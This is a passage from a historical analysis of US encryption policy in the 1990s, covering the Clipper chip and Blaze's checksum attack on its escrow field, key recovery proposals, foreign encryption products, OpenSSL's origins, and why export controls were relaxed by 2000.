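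The way the government introduced the chip added to the distrust. Companies and academics learned about it from *The New York Times*, and EFF complained that the administration had made its decision before hearing from the public. Of the 320 comments that NIST later received, two were favorable. The commenters were not a representative sample, but in a CNN/*Time* poll in March 1994, 80 percent of Americans opposed the chip. AT&T, which was about to sell Clipper devices, was among the 26 companies whose trade association criticized the plan as bad business.

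Buyers abroad had even less reason to accept keys held in Washington. The National Research Council thought it highly unlikely that foreign governments would buy the chip. The White House initially promised only to review exports case by case, and expected to approve them mainly for American companies' own communications abroad. Officials told the Council's committee that Clipper was more or less irrelevant to signals intelligence. Even if foreigners had used it, the NSA would have had to get keys one at a time for calls that might prove worthless, which would not have helped it sort large volumes of traffic.

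Criminals could also buy a different encryption product. Podesta accepted that some would, or that they would encrypt a call with another product before Clipper encrypted it again. Officials hoped to catch the careless ones, which the committee thought was plausible because criminals often use whatever is convenient and might forget that the police could get the key. But this could work only if Clipper became the ordinary choice in shops, and its secrecy, its price and people's distrust of it all made that unlikely.

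### The 16-bit checksum

In 1994 Blaze found a way to use Skipjack without giving the government a usable access field. The NSA had lent him samples of Tessera, a plug-in card that encrypted email and files and used the same escrow method as Clipper, and had agreed to let him publish his results.

To make users send the access field, the receiving chip refused to decrypt a message without one. But it could not check whether the field contained the right serial number or a correctly encrypted session key, because it did not have the sender's unit key. It could only test the checksum, which depended on the session key and on a starting value that changed each time, so a cheat could not reuse a field from an old message.

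A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a user who wanted to cheat could feed random 128-bit strings to his own chip until it accepted one, which took about 65,536 tries on average. According to Blaze, this took 28 minutes on his card. The receiving chip would accept the fake field and decrypt the message normally, but an agency that decrypted the field would find a meaningless serial number and no usable key.

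The finding did not let eavesdroppers break the encryption, and NIST (1994) quoted Blaze saying so in its reply. Blaze also agreed that the trick was of little use for live telephone calls, because each call would require a 28-minute wait. An email program, however, could run the search in the background. NIST also said that the NSA had already built further safeguards into the production version of the card, and that a criminal would find it easier to buy a different product.

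NIST explained that the designers had known about the weakness. Industry at first opposed any checksum because an error on a noisy line could stop a call from connecting. It later accepted one on the condition that the whole field stayed within 128 bits. The session key took 80 bits and the serial number 32, which left 16 for the checksum. A 32-bit checksum would have lengthened Blaze's attack from 28 minutes to about three and a half years.

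The public had turned against Clipper before Blaze published the paper that Kehl and colleagues describe as the "final death blow" to the chip. The paper was embarrassing, and *The New York Times* put it at the top of the front page. But Blaze later wrote that escrow would probably have failed even if the checksum had been sound, and his employer's sales figures support that view.

### Who bought it

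AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 units of the device by early 1996, according to the National Research Council. Two of its four models contained Clipper, and most buyers of the Clipper-only model were US government customers. AT&T did not advertise the escrow feature, so customers who did not know to ask might not have learned of it.

According to the caption of a photograph, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, the government was the device's only major customer, and most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years. Sessions had planned to buy 9,000. If the government bought close to that many, private demand was very small.

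Escrow did better where the government could choose the encryption its own staff used. The NSA asked for bids to supply 750,000 Fortezza cards, formerly called Tessera, for a Defense Department messaging system. Soldiers and officials had less reason to object because the messages belonged to their employer.

### Escrow without the chip

In July 1994 Vice President Gore wrote to Representative Maria Cantwell, who wanted looser export rules, that the administration would work with industry on a better system that would run in software, use a published cipher and let private companies hold the keys. After about a year with little public discussion, the administration proposed in 1995 to let companies export software with 64-bit keys as easily as 40-bit software if the keys were held in escrow.

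The draft conditions of November 1995 were strict:

- The product could not encrypt anything until an escrow agent had its key.
- The US government had to certify the agent, or a foreign government with a suitable agreement with the United States had to do so.
- Each message had to identify the agent and the key.
- Keys could not exceed 64 bits, and the product could not encrypt a message several times for extra strength.
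- It could exchange encrypted messages only with other products that met the same conditions.

The last condition would have made an escrowed program nearly useless to a customer whose correspondents used something else. The 64-bit limit is puzzling, because a government that can get the key does not need a short one. Officials probably wanted a fallback in case somebody defeated the escrow, as Blaze had just done. "Minimal Key Lengths" estimated that an intelligence agency with a $300 million machine would need about an hour to find a 64-bit key.

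In 1996 the software company Lotus made its own arrangement for the export version of Notes, a program for office email and shared documents. Notes used 64-bit keys but gave the NSA 24 bits of each one. The program attached those bits to the message, encrypted with a public key whose private key the NSA held. The agency then had to search only the other 40 bits, while anyone else had to search all 64. By the same estimates, this cut the agency's search time from an hour to 0.0002 seconds, while a company with $10 million of custom chips would have needed about a day. Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, had outlined the general method in September 1995. The method needed no outside escrow agent, so the NSA could read a message without asking anyone for a key or showing a court order.

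### Export approval as an incentive

The administration could not make private companies adopt escrow without a new law, which it had promised not to seek. But it could already refuse to let them export strong encryption. Blaze described escrow as a carrot next to the stick of the arms export laws. These were the choices for a company that wanted to sell software through foreign shops in 1996:

| Version of the product | Export approval | Who could read the messages |
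|---|---|---|
| 40-bit key | Quick | Anyone who could borrow enough computers |
| 64-bit key, 24 bits given to the NSA | Granted to Lotus | The NSA, after a 40-bit search |
| 64-bit key in escrow | Quick, under the 1995 proposal | Agencies that could get the key from the escrow agent |
| 128-bit key, no escrow | Usually refused | Nobody without the key |

The offer could also have brought escrowed encryption to American users without a vote in Congress, because a company that built escrow into its export product might sell the same product at home to avoid maintaining two versions. Without the export rules, the government would have had little to offer companies in return for escrow.

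From the end of 1996, the Commerce Department explicitly offered export permission in exchange for key escrow, under the name "key recovery." Companies could export 56-bit products for a limited time if they committed to building key recovery, and could export stronger products that already had it. In its rule, the department anticipated a "worldwide key management infrastructure" based on escrow and recovery. Agents who held keys had to answer government requests within two hours, at any time of day.

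Easier export approval was a weak incentive because a company gained from it only if foreign customers would buy the approved product, and key recovery made the product less attractive to them.

### The 1997 expert paper

In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, eleven cryptographers and computer scientists (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) asked whether anyone could build such an infrastructure safely, setting aside whether the government should be able to read people's messages. Several of them, including Blaze, Diffie and Ronald Rivest, had already opposed the government's policy. Their argument applied to any scheme, because every version needed a highly sensitive key, or collection of keys, that somebody had to guard for years and yet could use quickly and without telling the owner.

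The keys held by recovery agents would tempt insiders and attract thieves, because stealing one agent's keys could expose all its customers. Splitting each key between agents reduces the danger but at least doubles the agents' costs, and they must still be able to combine the pieces quickly for the police. Two telephones can normally destroy the session key when a call ends, after which nobody can decrypt a recording of it, even by stealing every key that still exists. Key recovery removes this protection because somebody must keep the means to decrypt the call.

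The number of people involved made this harder. The United States alone had more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies. An agent would have two hours to confirm that a request came from a real officer, check the court order, find the right key and send it securely, which left little time to investigate a suspicious request. If officers proved their identity with digital signatures, a thief who stole an officer's signature key could use it to request other people's keys.

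Abelson and colleagues also answered the government's argument that businesses needed key recovery for themselves. They agreed that a company might want a spare key to its stored files in case an employee lost one or left. But the company could keep that key in its own office, and would not need to recover it without the employee's knowledge or within two hours at night. Almost nobody needs a spare key for a telephone call, because the callers can dial again if the key fails. The police wanted access to calls most of all, but companies had no commercial reason to provide it.

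"The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption" warned that a worldwide system could cost many billions of dollars, though it did not calculate the figure, and noted that nobody had produced a workable economic model for one. Its strongest evidence was that researchers had found several faults in the NSA's escrow standard, even though the NSA was perhaps the most capable cryptographic organization in the world. This is good evidence against the system that officials wanted, which had to cover most of the world's encryption to be useful. It does not prove that a small system inside one company or agency would fail, and the paper noted that companies could manage their own keys. The 1998 edition called the paper's main finding "substantively unchallenged".

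### Foreign governments decline

The American plan needed other governments to join because a French or German company was unlikely to leave its keys with an American agent. The draft conditions allowed foreign agents only if their governments had agreements with the United States.

In early 1997 the United States asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, to recommend key recovery. Under the OECD's final guidelines, according to a summary by W3C, the web's standards body, national policies "may allow lawful access" to messages or keys, as long as they respect principles such as privacy as far as possible. Each country could therefore adopt key recovery, so Kehl and colleagues go too far when they describe the guidelines as a statement against it. But no country had to adopt it, and a criminal or a cautious company could use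 products from one that did not.

The European Commission was more critical. In an October 1997 report, it rejected the American proposals, saying they would undermine privacy, threaten economic growth and probably fail to stop criminals. *The New York Times* judged that the report all but doomed the effort to build a global system. American companies that added key recovery to qualify for export would now compete in Europe with products that lacked it.

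## Could foreign buyers get strong encryption without American suppliers?

Foreign buyers could get strong encryption without American suppliers if they were willing to install a separate program. By 1993 companies in 21 foreign countries sold encryption products, and nearly half of those products used DES, which American firms could not ordinarily export. Buyers who wanted encryption inside a word processor or a database had far less choice, because American companies dominated those markets and the export rules kept the encryption in their exports weak. Critics of the controls cited the availability of separate programs, while defenders cited the lack of strong encryption in foreign buyers' office software. From 1995, programmers outside the United States wrote free code that let anyone build strong encryption into other software, and the export rules of America's allies did little to stop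 them.

### Counting the foreign products

In 1993 officials argued that American companies lost no sales because of the controls, since no foreign products competed with theirs. The Software Publishers Association, the trade group behind the 40-bit agreement, commissioned a survey to check. It became known as the TIS survey, after Trusted Information Systems, the Maryland security company that continued it until 1997.

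Stephen Walker, the company's president, told a House subcommittee that the researchers gathered product brochures, trade articles and replies to requests posted on the internet, and phoned manufacturers when something was unclear (*Testimony by Stephen T. Walker*, 1993). They counted hardware and software that encrypted text, files or data, but not telephone or fax devices. By October 1993 they had found 264 foreign products, of which 123 used DES. To check that foreign suppliers would sell to them, they ordered DES products from Denmark, Germany, Israel and Britain, and all four orders arrived. Walker had an interest in the result because the export rules restricted several of his company's products.

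Critics of the controls often cited the survey's March 1996 count of 1,181 products, but that worldwide total included American ones. The survey had found 450 foreign products when the company briefed the National Research Council's committee. The committee noted that the company had brochures for every product on its list but actual copies of fewer than 10 percent. The survey is good evidence that foreign firms offered encryption, but much weaker evidence of how well it worked or how many people bought it.

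An official made a similar objection in July 1993, telling a government advisory board that the existence of foreign products was not enough and that somebody had to assess their effect on the market. Walker replied that for other goods the Commerce Department asked only whether a foreign product existed.

In late 1994 the president's national security advisor ordered the Commerce Department and the NSA to study the market for encryption software. They finished in July 1995 and released a declassified version on 11 January 1996 (Federation of American Scientists, *PRD/NSC 48*). According to the executive summary (Banisar 1996, *EPIC*), 75 percent of the general-purpose software on foreign markets (word processors, spreadsheets and databases) was American. Every general-purpose program with encryption that the Commerce Department found was also American.

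The same summary confirms that foreign companies, mostly in Western Europe, sold a significant number of programs made only for security. Shops rarely stocked them, so customers usually had to contact the manufacturer. The NSA obtained 28 of these programs from ten countries and judged some less secure than advertised. Outsiders could not check this judgment because the agency had blacked out the details.

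The third study, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), came from George Washington University in June 1999. It updated the TIS survey, mostly through web searches, and found 805 foreign products. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than DES, such as triple-DES or the Swiss cipher IDEA. Americans for Computer Privacy, which lobbied against the controls, paid for part of the work.

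Hoffman and colleagues also counted 512 foreign companies in at least 67 countries, but this count overstates how widespread the industry was because it includes distributors. Only 35 countries had a manufacturer. In the 1993 survey, a single British company had distributors in 13 countries.

| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TIS survey, March 1996 | Hardware and software, including American products | 1,181 products |
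| Commerce Department and NSA, January 1996 | Software only, with office programs separate from security programs | No foreign office program with encryption, but many foreign security programs |
| Hoffman and colleagues, June 1999 | Foreign hardware and software, plus foreign makers and distributors | 805 products and 512 companies |

These results are compatible. A German program that encrypted files would add one to the first and third totals without affecting the government's finding about word processors. None of the studies measured how many people abroad were encrypting their messages.

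### A separate tool or a built-in feature

Suppose an accountant in Copenhagen wants to email a confidential spreadsheet to a client. If she uses a separate encryption tool, she has to buy it, save the spreadsheet, open the tool, choose a key and encrypt the file. Her client needs a compatible tool and a safe way to learn the key. If the spreadsheet and email programs have encryption built in, they can do most of this for her.

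A person with a valuable secret might take the trouble to use a separate encryption tool, but most people would not. The National Research Council's committee concluded that separate products threatened signals intelligence less because people used them less. Large companies, which bought most business software, were also reluctant to depend on free programs from the internet because no established firm supported them.

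A separate file encryption tool also couldn't protect a card number typed into a shop's web page, because the browser and the shop's computer encrypt that traffic between them. Foreign firms strengthened the American browser instead of replacing it. *Encryption Policy and Market Trends* (Denning, 1997) describes SafePassage, a foreign-made add-on that sat between a 40-bit browser and the internet. It took the browser's weakly encrypted traffic and passed it to the website with 128-bit encryption. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a similar product. Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By September 1998, Brokat had half the European market for internet banking software, according to a panel that advised the US government.

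### How good were the foreign products?

Many foreign encryption products handled keys badly. The National Research Council's committee read the brochures and manuals that TIS had collected and found products with sound ciphers that let users choose very weak keys. One British program accepted a key of a single character, though its manual advised against using fewer than six. The program recognized only letters and digits and ignored case, so a six-character key had about 2.2 billion possible values, roughly as many as a 31-bit key. At the speed Andrew Twyman reached on a single computer in 1996, a full search would take about 44 minutes.

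The manual for another foreign product suggested basing a key on a person's name, such as "billbum" for Bill. An Israeli product came with a "super-password" supplied by the manufacturer. A second British product recommended one master key for a whole organization so that staff could share files. The committee thought its list probably understated the problems, since a company's own brochures would show its product at its best.

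American products had similar faults. The committee cited a *Macworld* review of eight popular American programs with built-in encryption. A reviewer with no training in cryptography opened the protected files of four in under two hours. In 1995 Ian Goldberg and David Wagner found that Netscape's browser chose its keys so predictably that they could work one out in less than a minute. The committee had no reason to believe that American security programs were better on average than foreign ones. Hoffman and colleagues reached the same conclusion from products they had bought or downloaded, but gave only a general judgment.

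Buyers could not easily tell a good encryption product from a bad one. The Commerce Department and the NSA found that customers relied on the label and sometimes chose a foreign program marked "DES" over an American one with an apparently weaker cipher. Poor foreign products could therefore hurt American sales while leaving their users' messages readable by the NSA.

### Writing the code again abroad

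Programmers abroad who could write their own equivalent of an American program did not need to smuggle it out, as somebody had done with PGP. An early example is Kerberos, an identity-checking program. MIT's version with the encryption removed was known as Bones, and in a letter posted as *Commodity Jurisdiction success for Kerberos Bones!* (1994) the State Department released it to the Commerce Department's control. Eric Young, a programmer at Bond University in Australia, added his own version of the DES cipher to Bones and called the result eBones, according to Safari Books Online's *Kerberos 4*. A user who signed as ascs reported that eBones worked very well and was available from many servers. Swedish programmers later wrote most of Heimdal, a free version of the next Kerberos, because of the American export rules, according to FreeBSD, a project that distributes a free operating system.

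Young's next project, SSLeay, had much more influence. He began writing it in April 1995 as a free library of code for SSL, the method Netscape's browser used to encrypt traffic with websites. In a message to the cypherpunks list that August, he said he had written all of it from public material, mostly outside his working hours, and that it could already exchange encrypted data with Netscape's programs. His colleague Tim Hudson had added it to Mosaic, another browser, and to standard programs for file transfer and remote login.

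Young could offer the 128-bit encryption that Netscape could not export. McLellan (1999), in *RSA Down Under*, explains why this was possible. The RSA patent did not reach Australia, which controlled encryption software on disks but had never extended its rules to the internet. In June 1998 an Australian defense official suggested prosecuting Young and Hudson under a law on weapons of mass destruction. Newspapers mocked him, and the communications minister said that he expected policy to move "in favour of commerce rather than law enforcement". (McLellan was a consultant to the parent company of RSA Data Security, which by then employed both programmers.)

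In 1995 the Commerce Department and the NSA found no foreign office program with encryption. In 1998 Netscape published the source code of its browser with the encryption removed. An Australian team led by Young and Hudson was able to put full-strength SSL back overnight because the difficult code already existed, and anyone in the world could download the result.

Other programmers took over SSLeay when its two developers joined RSA Data Security, and released it as OpenSSL on 23 December 1998. sameer (1998) announced the project for the Californian company C2Net and said the programmers would distribute the code from a website outside the United States. C2Net had paid for some of the recent work, and according to OpenSSL (2018), C2Net's web server, Stronghold, already offered strong encryption to customers worldwide. McLellan wrote that the law barred Americans from joining the international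 project. The controls thus kept American programmers out of the project, while foreign users could still get the code.

### Foreign partners and subsidiaries

The export rules also left American companies some legal ways to profit from encryption they could not export. They could sell a program without encryption to a foreign firm that would add its own cipher. The National Research Council's committee described two other ways. An American company could work with an independent firm abroad that built products from publicly available knowledge. A foreign company could buy an American one that already owned encryption products, and officials generally did not try to recover those products.

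In February 1996, RSA Data Security announced a partnership of the first kind, in which it would help pay for Chinese government scientists to develop new encryption software. The committee thought this software might be stronger than anything RSA could easily export. It reported only the plan, not a finished product, so the case shows a gap in the rules but doesn't show that China obtained better encryption through it.

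In January 1999, RSA's Australian subsidiary introduced a strong encryption toolkit based on SSLeay that it could sell around the world (announcement posted by John Young, 1999, as *RSA Gets SSLeay, Eric, Tim*). The US Commerce Department accepted this on the condition that no American technology or staff had helped to make the toolkit. According to McLellan, Eric Young and Hudson spent months proving that to American officials, and they rewrote any part of SSLeay for which they could not document a foreign source. For RC4, RSA's own cipher, Eric Young worked from published conference papers, and RSA's engineers brought in the original code to show that his was different.

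Developing encryption software abroad was slow and expensive, and it carried a legal risk. A large bank told the National Research Council's committee that if even one American citizen worked on its encryption software in England, the software might fall under US controls.

### What America's allies would agree to

The United States could have closed these gaps only if other countries had applied similar limits. During the Cold War, 17 Western and allied countries coordinated their export controls through CoCom, a committee set up to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc and China. In 1991, CoCom decided to allow exports of mass-market encryption software, including software in the public domain. Most members followed this decision, but the United States kept its own stricter rules (Koops 2005, *Crypto Law Survey*).

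CoCom dissolved in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996 with more than 30 members, including Russia. Wassenaar dropped the veto that CoCom members had over one another's sales, and it names no target countries (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019, *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*). Each government decides how to write the agreed control list into its own law. Israel was not a member. It was home to Check Point, which in 1997 had the largest share of the world market for firewalls (programs that filter network traffic).

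The Wassenaar Arrangement at first kept CoCom's exemption for mass-market software, though the United States, Australia, France, New Zealand and Russia controlled such software anyway. In Vienna on 2 and 3 December 1998, the members narrowed the exemption to require a license for mass-market software with keys longer than 64 bits. For other encryption products with a shared key, the threshold was 56 bits. Public-domain software, including programs such as OpenSSL, stayed exempt, and the members did not clearly address exports over the internet.

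European governments accepted the new Wassenaar limits but applied them loosely. From April 1999, companies could export mass-market encryption of any key length to other European Union countries under a general license. Officials in Canada, Finland and Ireland, all of which wanted an encryption industry, indicated that the agreement would barely change how they handled exports. McLellan pointed out that a license requirement hardly slows a sale if the government grants the license quickly and predictably. In December 2000, the Wassenaar members dropped the 64-bit limit on mass-market products.

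Most foreign producers were in countries whose governments had exempted free software from the Wassenaar limits and dropped the limit on mass-market products after two years. The US Department of Commerce still argued in 2001 that controls could be "very effective", because those countries shared American security concerns.

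## Why did the US government give up most of the controls by 2000?

The government gave up most of the controls because key recovery, its preferred alternative, had failed, while online businesses and a majority of the House of Representatives were demanding strong encryption. It relaxed the controls in stages from late 1996 to January 2000, freeing sales to banks well before sales to ordinary buyers. Foreign products, court rulings and the ease of copying software added pressure, but none of these alone explains the timing. For example, PGP had been available abroad for more than eight years when the main limits ended.

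### The rules from 1996 to 2000

On 1 October 1996 Vice President Gore announced that commercial encryption would move from the State Department's Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list, and President Clinton ordered the move on 15 November. Commerce's rules were normally lighter, but encryption was subject to special conditions. For other goods, the department had to consider whether similar products were available abroad, but it did not have to do so for encryption, according to the Congressional Research Service. The White House's *Executive Order 13026* (1996) also gave the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, a vote on the committees that reviewed encryption exports. In an accompanying memorandum, the White House warned that encryption would return to the Munitions List if Congress passed a new export law too weak to control it.

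Each later step let companies ship more products without a license for each sale:

| Date | What companies could export | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| December 1996 | 56-bit products | A promise to build key recovery within two years |
| December 1996 | Key recovery products of any key length | A government-approved agent to hold the keys |
| May 1997 | Products of any key length designed for financial transactions | A one-time government review |
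| September 1998 | 56-bit products, to nearly every country | A one-time review, with no key recovery |
| September 1998 | Products of any key length, to insurers, health organizations, online merchants and American companies' subsidiaries | A one-time review and some limits on use |
| January 2000 | Products of any key length, to any company or individual in nearly every country | A one-time review, and reports on some sales |
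| January 2000 | Published source code | Telling the Commerce Department where it was |
| October 2000 | Products of any key length, to governments in the European Union and eight other countries | A one-time review |

The September 1998 changes took effect at the end of that year. The White House announced most of the January 2000 changes on 16 September 1999.

In early 1996, the imaginary Oregon company that wanted to sell a 128-bit email program in Hamburg shops could sell only a 40-bit version there. From that December it could sell a 56-bit version if it promised to build key recovery, and from the end of 1998 it could do so without the promise. By then it could also sell the 128-bit version to a German health insurer, but not to a shop. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let it ship the 128-bit version to any shop in Germany 30 days after submitting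 it for review, unless officials objected.

### What stayed under control

Companies still had to submit most products for review and report many foreign sales. They needed a license to sell non-retail products to foreign governments. The rules defined retail products by factors such as sales volume, distribution method and how much support customers needed. Exports to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria remained restricted.

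In the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), a reporter asked why sales to governments still needed licenses. Commerce Secretary William Daley mentioned foreign policy, and Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre added, "Because we insisted on it." Officials were reluctant to call the change a retreat. Attorney General Janet Reno said in her prepared remarks that it substantially relaxed export controls, but when a reporter asked whether it was a relaxation, she said no.

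The new rules did much less to delay the spread of strong encryption, but they still let the government see what the industry was selling. Hamre said the agencies wanted reports on products already exported because they needed to know what was in use so they could develop tools against it.

### Could anyone control a file that copies perfectly?

In its 1996 study, the National Research Council explained why software is harder to control than other munitions. Officials can control an encryption device roughly as they control a weapon, because somebody has to build and ship it. But a floppy disk containing an encryption program looks like any other disk, and the program can also be sent abroad over a telephone line. Copies are perfect and cost almost nothing, so people abroad can make an unlimited number from a single program. People can also carry algorithms across a border in their heads.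 The committee added that the hostile countries the United States most wanted to listen to were the most likely to pirate American software.

This is a strong argument that export controls could not keep encryption from a determined user, but a much weaker one that they could not slow its adoption by everyone else. Most business customers wanted software from established sellers, who had more to lose by breaking the law than people who gave programs away. The government could therefore influence the encryption in the browser Netscape offered to foreigners, even though it could do nothing about copies of PGP on a server in Norway.

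The dates also count against copying as the main cause. If copying had made the controls pointless, they should have ended soon after PGP reached Usenet in June 1991, but officials kept the 40-bit limit on most mass-market software until the end of 1996. Officials should also have freed programs for the general public first, because these were the easiest to copy and the hardest to trace. Instead, they freed sales to banks early, even though they could check what a bank did with a product, and did not free programs for the general public until 2000.

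Copying mattered more near the end, because each partial relaxation put more strong products abroad. In August 1999 a panel that advised the president on encryption exports warned of "the difficulty of controlling mass-market products" once companies could export them to even a few industries (quoted in Kehl et al.). The panel recommended allowing 128-bit keys in these products. The September decision went further, and the panel probably had little influence on it. When a reporter asked whether officials had considered the panel's advice, Daley replied that they had a meeting the following week.

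The rules for source code fit the copying argument best, because officials stopped trying to control who received copies. From January 2000, anyone could post free source code after sending the Commerce Department its internet address or a copy. The Bureau of Export Administration stated that posting code where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly exporting it to a banned country.

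### Online business and the $35 billion estimate

*Preserving America's Privacy and Security in the Next Century* (Cohen, Reno and colleagues, 1999), a report to the president, listed the need for strong encryption in electronic commerce first among the reasons the old policy had become hard to maintain. The order in which officials relaxed the controls supports this explanation. They extended the old exemption for banking to more financial products in 1997 and to insurers, health organizations and online merchants in 1998, as those industries moved business onto the internet.

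Exempting one industry at a time became awkward once people began to shop online, because the general public then needed strong encryption too. Hamre complained that the rules had come to depend on the country, the industry, the key length and the trading partner, and that this complexity led to mistakes and security risks.

Industry groups tried to put a price on the controls. The National Research Council collected several of their estimates:

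- The Software Publishers Association cited a survey that found $160 million in known losses in 1993.
- The Business Software Alliance estimated in 1993 that $6 billion to $9 billion of American companies' revenue was at risk.
- The Computer Systems Policy Project estimated in 1995 that the controls would put $3 billion to $6 billion of encryption sales at risk in 2000, along with $30 billion to $60 billion in sales of related computer systems.

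The committee could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, partly because it was hard to decide what counted as a lost sale. A customer who bought a German product might have chosen it for its encryption, price or service, and might never have told the American company why. It was also hard to decide how much of a product's value to count. Customers bought Lotus Notes to work together on documents, but if weak encryption put them off, Lotus lost the price of the whole program.

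The most widely cited estimate of the controls' cost came from the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington research group, in April 1998. Its main author, Erik Olbeter, calculated that the controls would cost the United States at least $35 billion, and possibly $95 billion or $96 billion, from 1998 to 2002. Gillogly (1998), in *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B*, relayed a newspaper's report that this was the first systematic calculation by an organization outside the high-tech industry. The estimate included direct losses to that industry and indirect losses, such as the savings companies missed when security worries kept them off cheaper networks. *Current Risks*, a Stanford University web page, lists the components as lost software sales, lower confidence in online commerce, lower sales of networking equipment and "spillover" effects.

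The low estimate works out to $7 billion a year, about what the Business Software Alliance had claimed in 1993. The high one is much less certain because it depends on how fast online commerce would have grown without the controls, which nobody could observe. A news item that McCullagh (1998) posted as *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs* raised the possibility that the figures were just guesses. It reported that the institute's high estimate rose to $140 billion if the government also required key escrow, which implies that escrow would cost about $44 billion over five years. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that compulsory escrow would cost consumers $200 million to $2 billion a year, or at most $10 billion over five years. The institute may have included costs to others besides consumers, but the gap is still very large.

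William Reinsch, the Commerce official responsible for the controls, complained to the news column *Bytes* that the institute offered "no constructive alternative," but he did not challenge the figure (Oldfield, 1998). Five months later the administration freed exports to several of the industries that the controls had hindered. The change is consistent with commercial pressure, but companies had been claiming billions of dollars in losses since 1993, so the estimates alone cannot explain its timing.

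### Two bills that never passed

In March 1996 Representative Bob Goodlatte introduced the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act. It would have affirmed Americans' right to use and sell encryption, barred the government from requiring key escrow and removed most export limits, including those on key length. In May Senator Conrad Burns introduced the Promotion of Commerce Online in the Digital Era (Pro-CODE) Act, which would also have barred compulsory escrow and limited the Commerce Department's power to set encryption standards for private users. When Gore announced the transfer to the Commerce Department that October, he said the plan met many of the aims of the bills before Congress.

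SAFE eventually had 258 sponsors, a majority of the House. In 1999 three House committees approved versions that would have loosened the controls, but the Armed Services and Intelligence committees approved much stricter ones. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a separate bill, the PROTECT Act. According to a Senate hearing record, it would have immediately freed exports of strong encryption products if foreign products of the same strength were generally available. None of these bills became law.

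The timing and terms of the September 1999 change roughly fit the view that Congress forced it. The administration acted when the full House looked likely to vote on SAFE that fall. Its plan gave the sponsors most of what they wanted by freeing most exports, but kept what the agencies most valued, the review and the reports on sales. Hamre said SAFE and the PROTECT Act would have removed these safeguards. He also said he had asked the chairmen of the House Armed Services and Intelligence committees for protection from such legislation.

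The sponsors could not have passed their bill over the veto Clinton had threatened, however. An override would have taken two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House if every member voted. A commentary that the mailing list Information Security News circulated that month argued that the bill's opponents in the Senate could also have blocked it with a filibuster. It suggested that Gore's presidential campaign was a better explanation, since he was in Silicon Valley around the time of the announcement. The evidence for this is thin. When a reporter asked how closely Gore had been involved, Reno could recall about two meetings with him. But a House majority for the bill was a problem for the administration even if the bill never became law, because a veto would have meant a public fight with the computer industry a year before a presidential election.

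### Foreign products and allied rules

Officials openly cited foreign suppliers as a reason to change the policy. Cohen and colleagues pointed to the "growing sophistication of foreign encryption products" and the growing number of vendors. Daley said the January rules adjusted the policy to "marketplace realities", according to USIS's *Clinton Administration Streamlines Encryption Rules* (2000), a government news release.

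Surveys had found hundreds of foreign encryption products since 1993, but the administration ignored them for years and in 1996 exempted encryption from the usual test of foreign availability. The timing of the 1999 announcement makes more sense if the kind of product mattered more than the number. Separate foreign encryption programs did not compete with American office software or browsers, but developers could use OpenSSL, released in December 1998, to build strong encryption into other programs. When the announcement came less than a year later, the controls were less able to keep strong encryption out of ordinary software abroad.

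Allied governments had less influence on the September announcement. The United States promised to free mass-market software of any key length only nine months after the Wassenaar members agreed to require licenses above 64 bits. It was therefore relaxing its controls further than the agreed rules did, although European governments were applying those rules loosely.

Concern about European competition does explain the changes of October 2000. When the January rules came out, American companies feared that the European Union would let encryption move freely among its members and some other countries. The Bureau of Export Administration promised that American exporters would not be at a disadvantage if that happened. In October it ended the 30-day wait for sales to the European Union and eight other countries, along with the special restrictions on sales to their governments.

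### The effect of the court cases

The Ninth Circuit ruled for Daniel Bernstein four months before the September announcement. The government had reason to worry about how the case would end, but the court rulings do not explain the main changes well. When Judge Patel ruled against the government in 1996 and 1997, it appealed. The September plan mainly freed finished products, which companies sold as object code, and no appeals court had decided whether the First Amendment protected object code.

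The lawsuits are a more likely explanation for the January rules on source code, which went further than the September plan and ended licensing for academics like Bernstein who wanted to post their code. A larger panel of the Ninth Circuit was then due to rehear his case, and the lawsuit probably helped to shape this part of the rules, though no official said so. Companies, privacy groups and internet advocates had also criticized the draft rules, and the Commerce Department said it was partly taking account of open-source software development.

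### Did the intelligence agencies find another way?

Hamre objected when reporters suggested that the White House had overruled the security agencies. He said the Defense Department had written the first draft of the new policy because it used computer networks more than anyone else and was as vulnerable as any other user. According to Cohen and colleagues, 95 percent of the department's communications traveled over public circuits or used commercial products. The department therefore had its own reason to want stronger encryption in commercial products.

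In 1999, officials still described new ways of reading encrypted messages as work to be done, so the relaxation does not show that the NSA had already found a method that made the controls unnecessary. Hamre expected a large research program and said the agencies would have had to develop new tools anyway, but he declined to discuss parts of the budget. When a reporter asked whether the government could read a terrorist's message encrypted with a key longer than 64 bits, Reno would not say how it might obtain evidence but thought it would be possible.

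The administration asked Congress to fund a Technical Support Center, where the FBI would help police forces deal with encryption. The ACLU's *Clinton Administration Relaxes Encryption Rules* (1999) put the request at $80 million and reported that the administration had dropped a plan to let police secretly enter homes and offices to disable computer security. Reno said industry had suggested the center during talks that began about a year earlier, and she cited those talks as her reason for supporting a policy she had previously opposed. The funding request and the talks may have made looser controls acceptable to the Justice Department, but the center was still mostly a proposal, so it could not yet have replaced the old controls.

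### Why the last step came in September 1999

Most of these pressures existed by 1996, when the administration still hoped that companies would build key recovery into their products in exchange for easier exports. It gave them until the end of 1998, when it would have to enforce the bargain or drop it. By September 1998, foreign governments had declined to require key recovery and few customers wanted it. The administration dropped the requirement that month.

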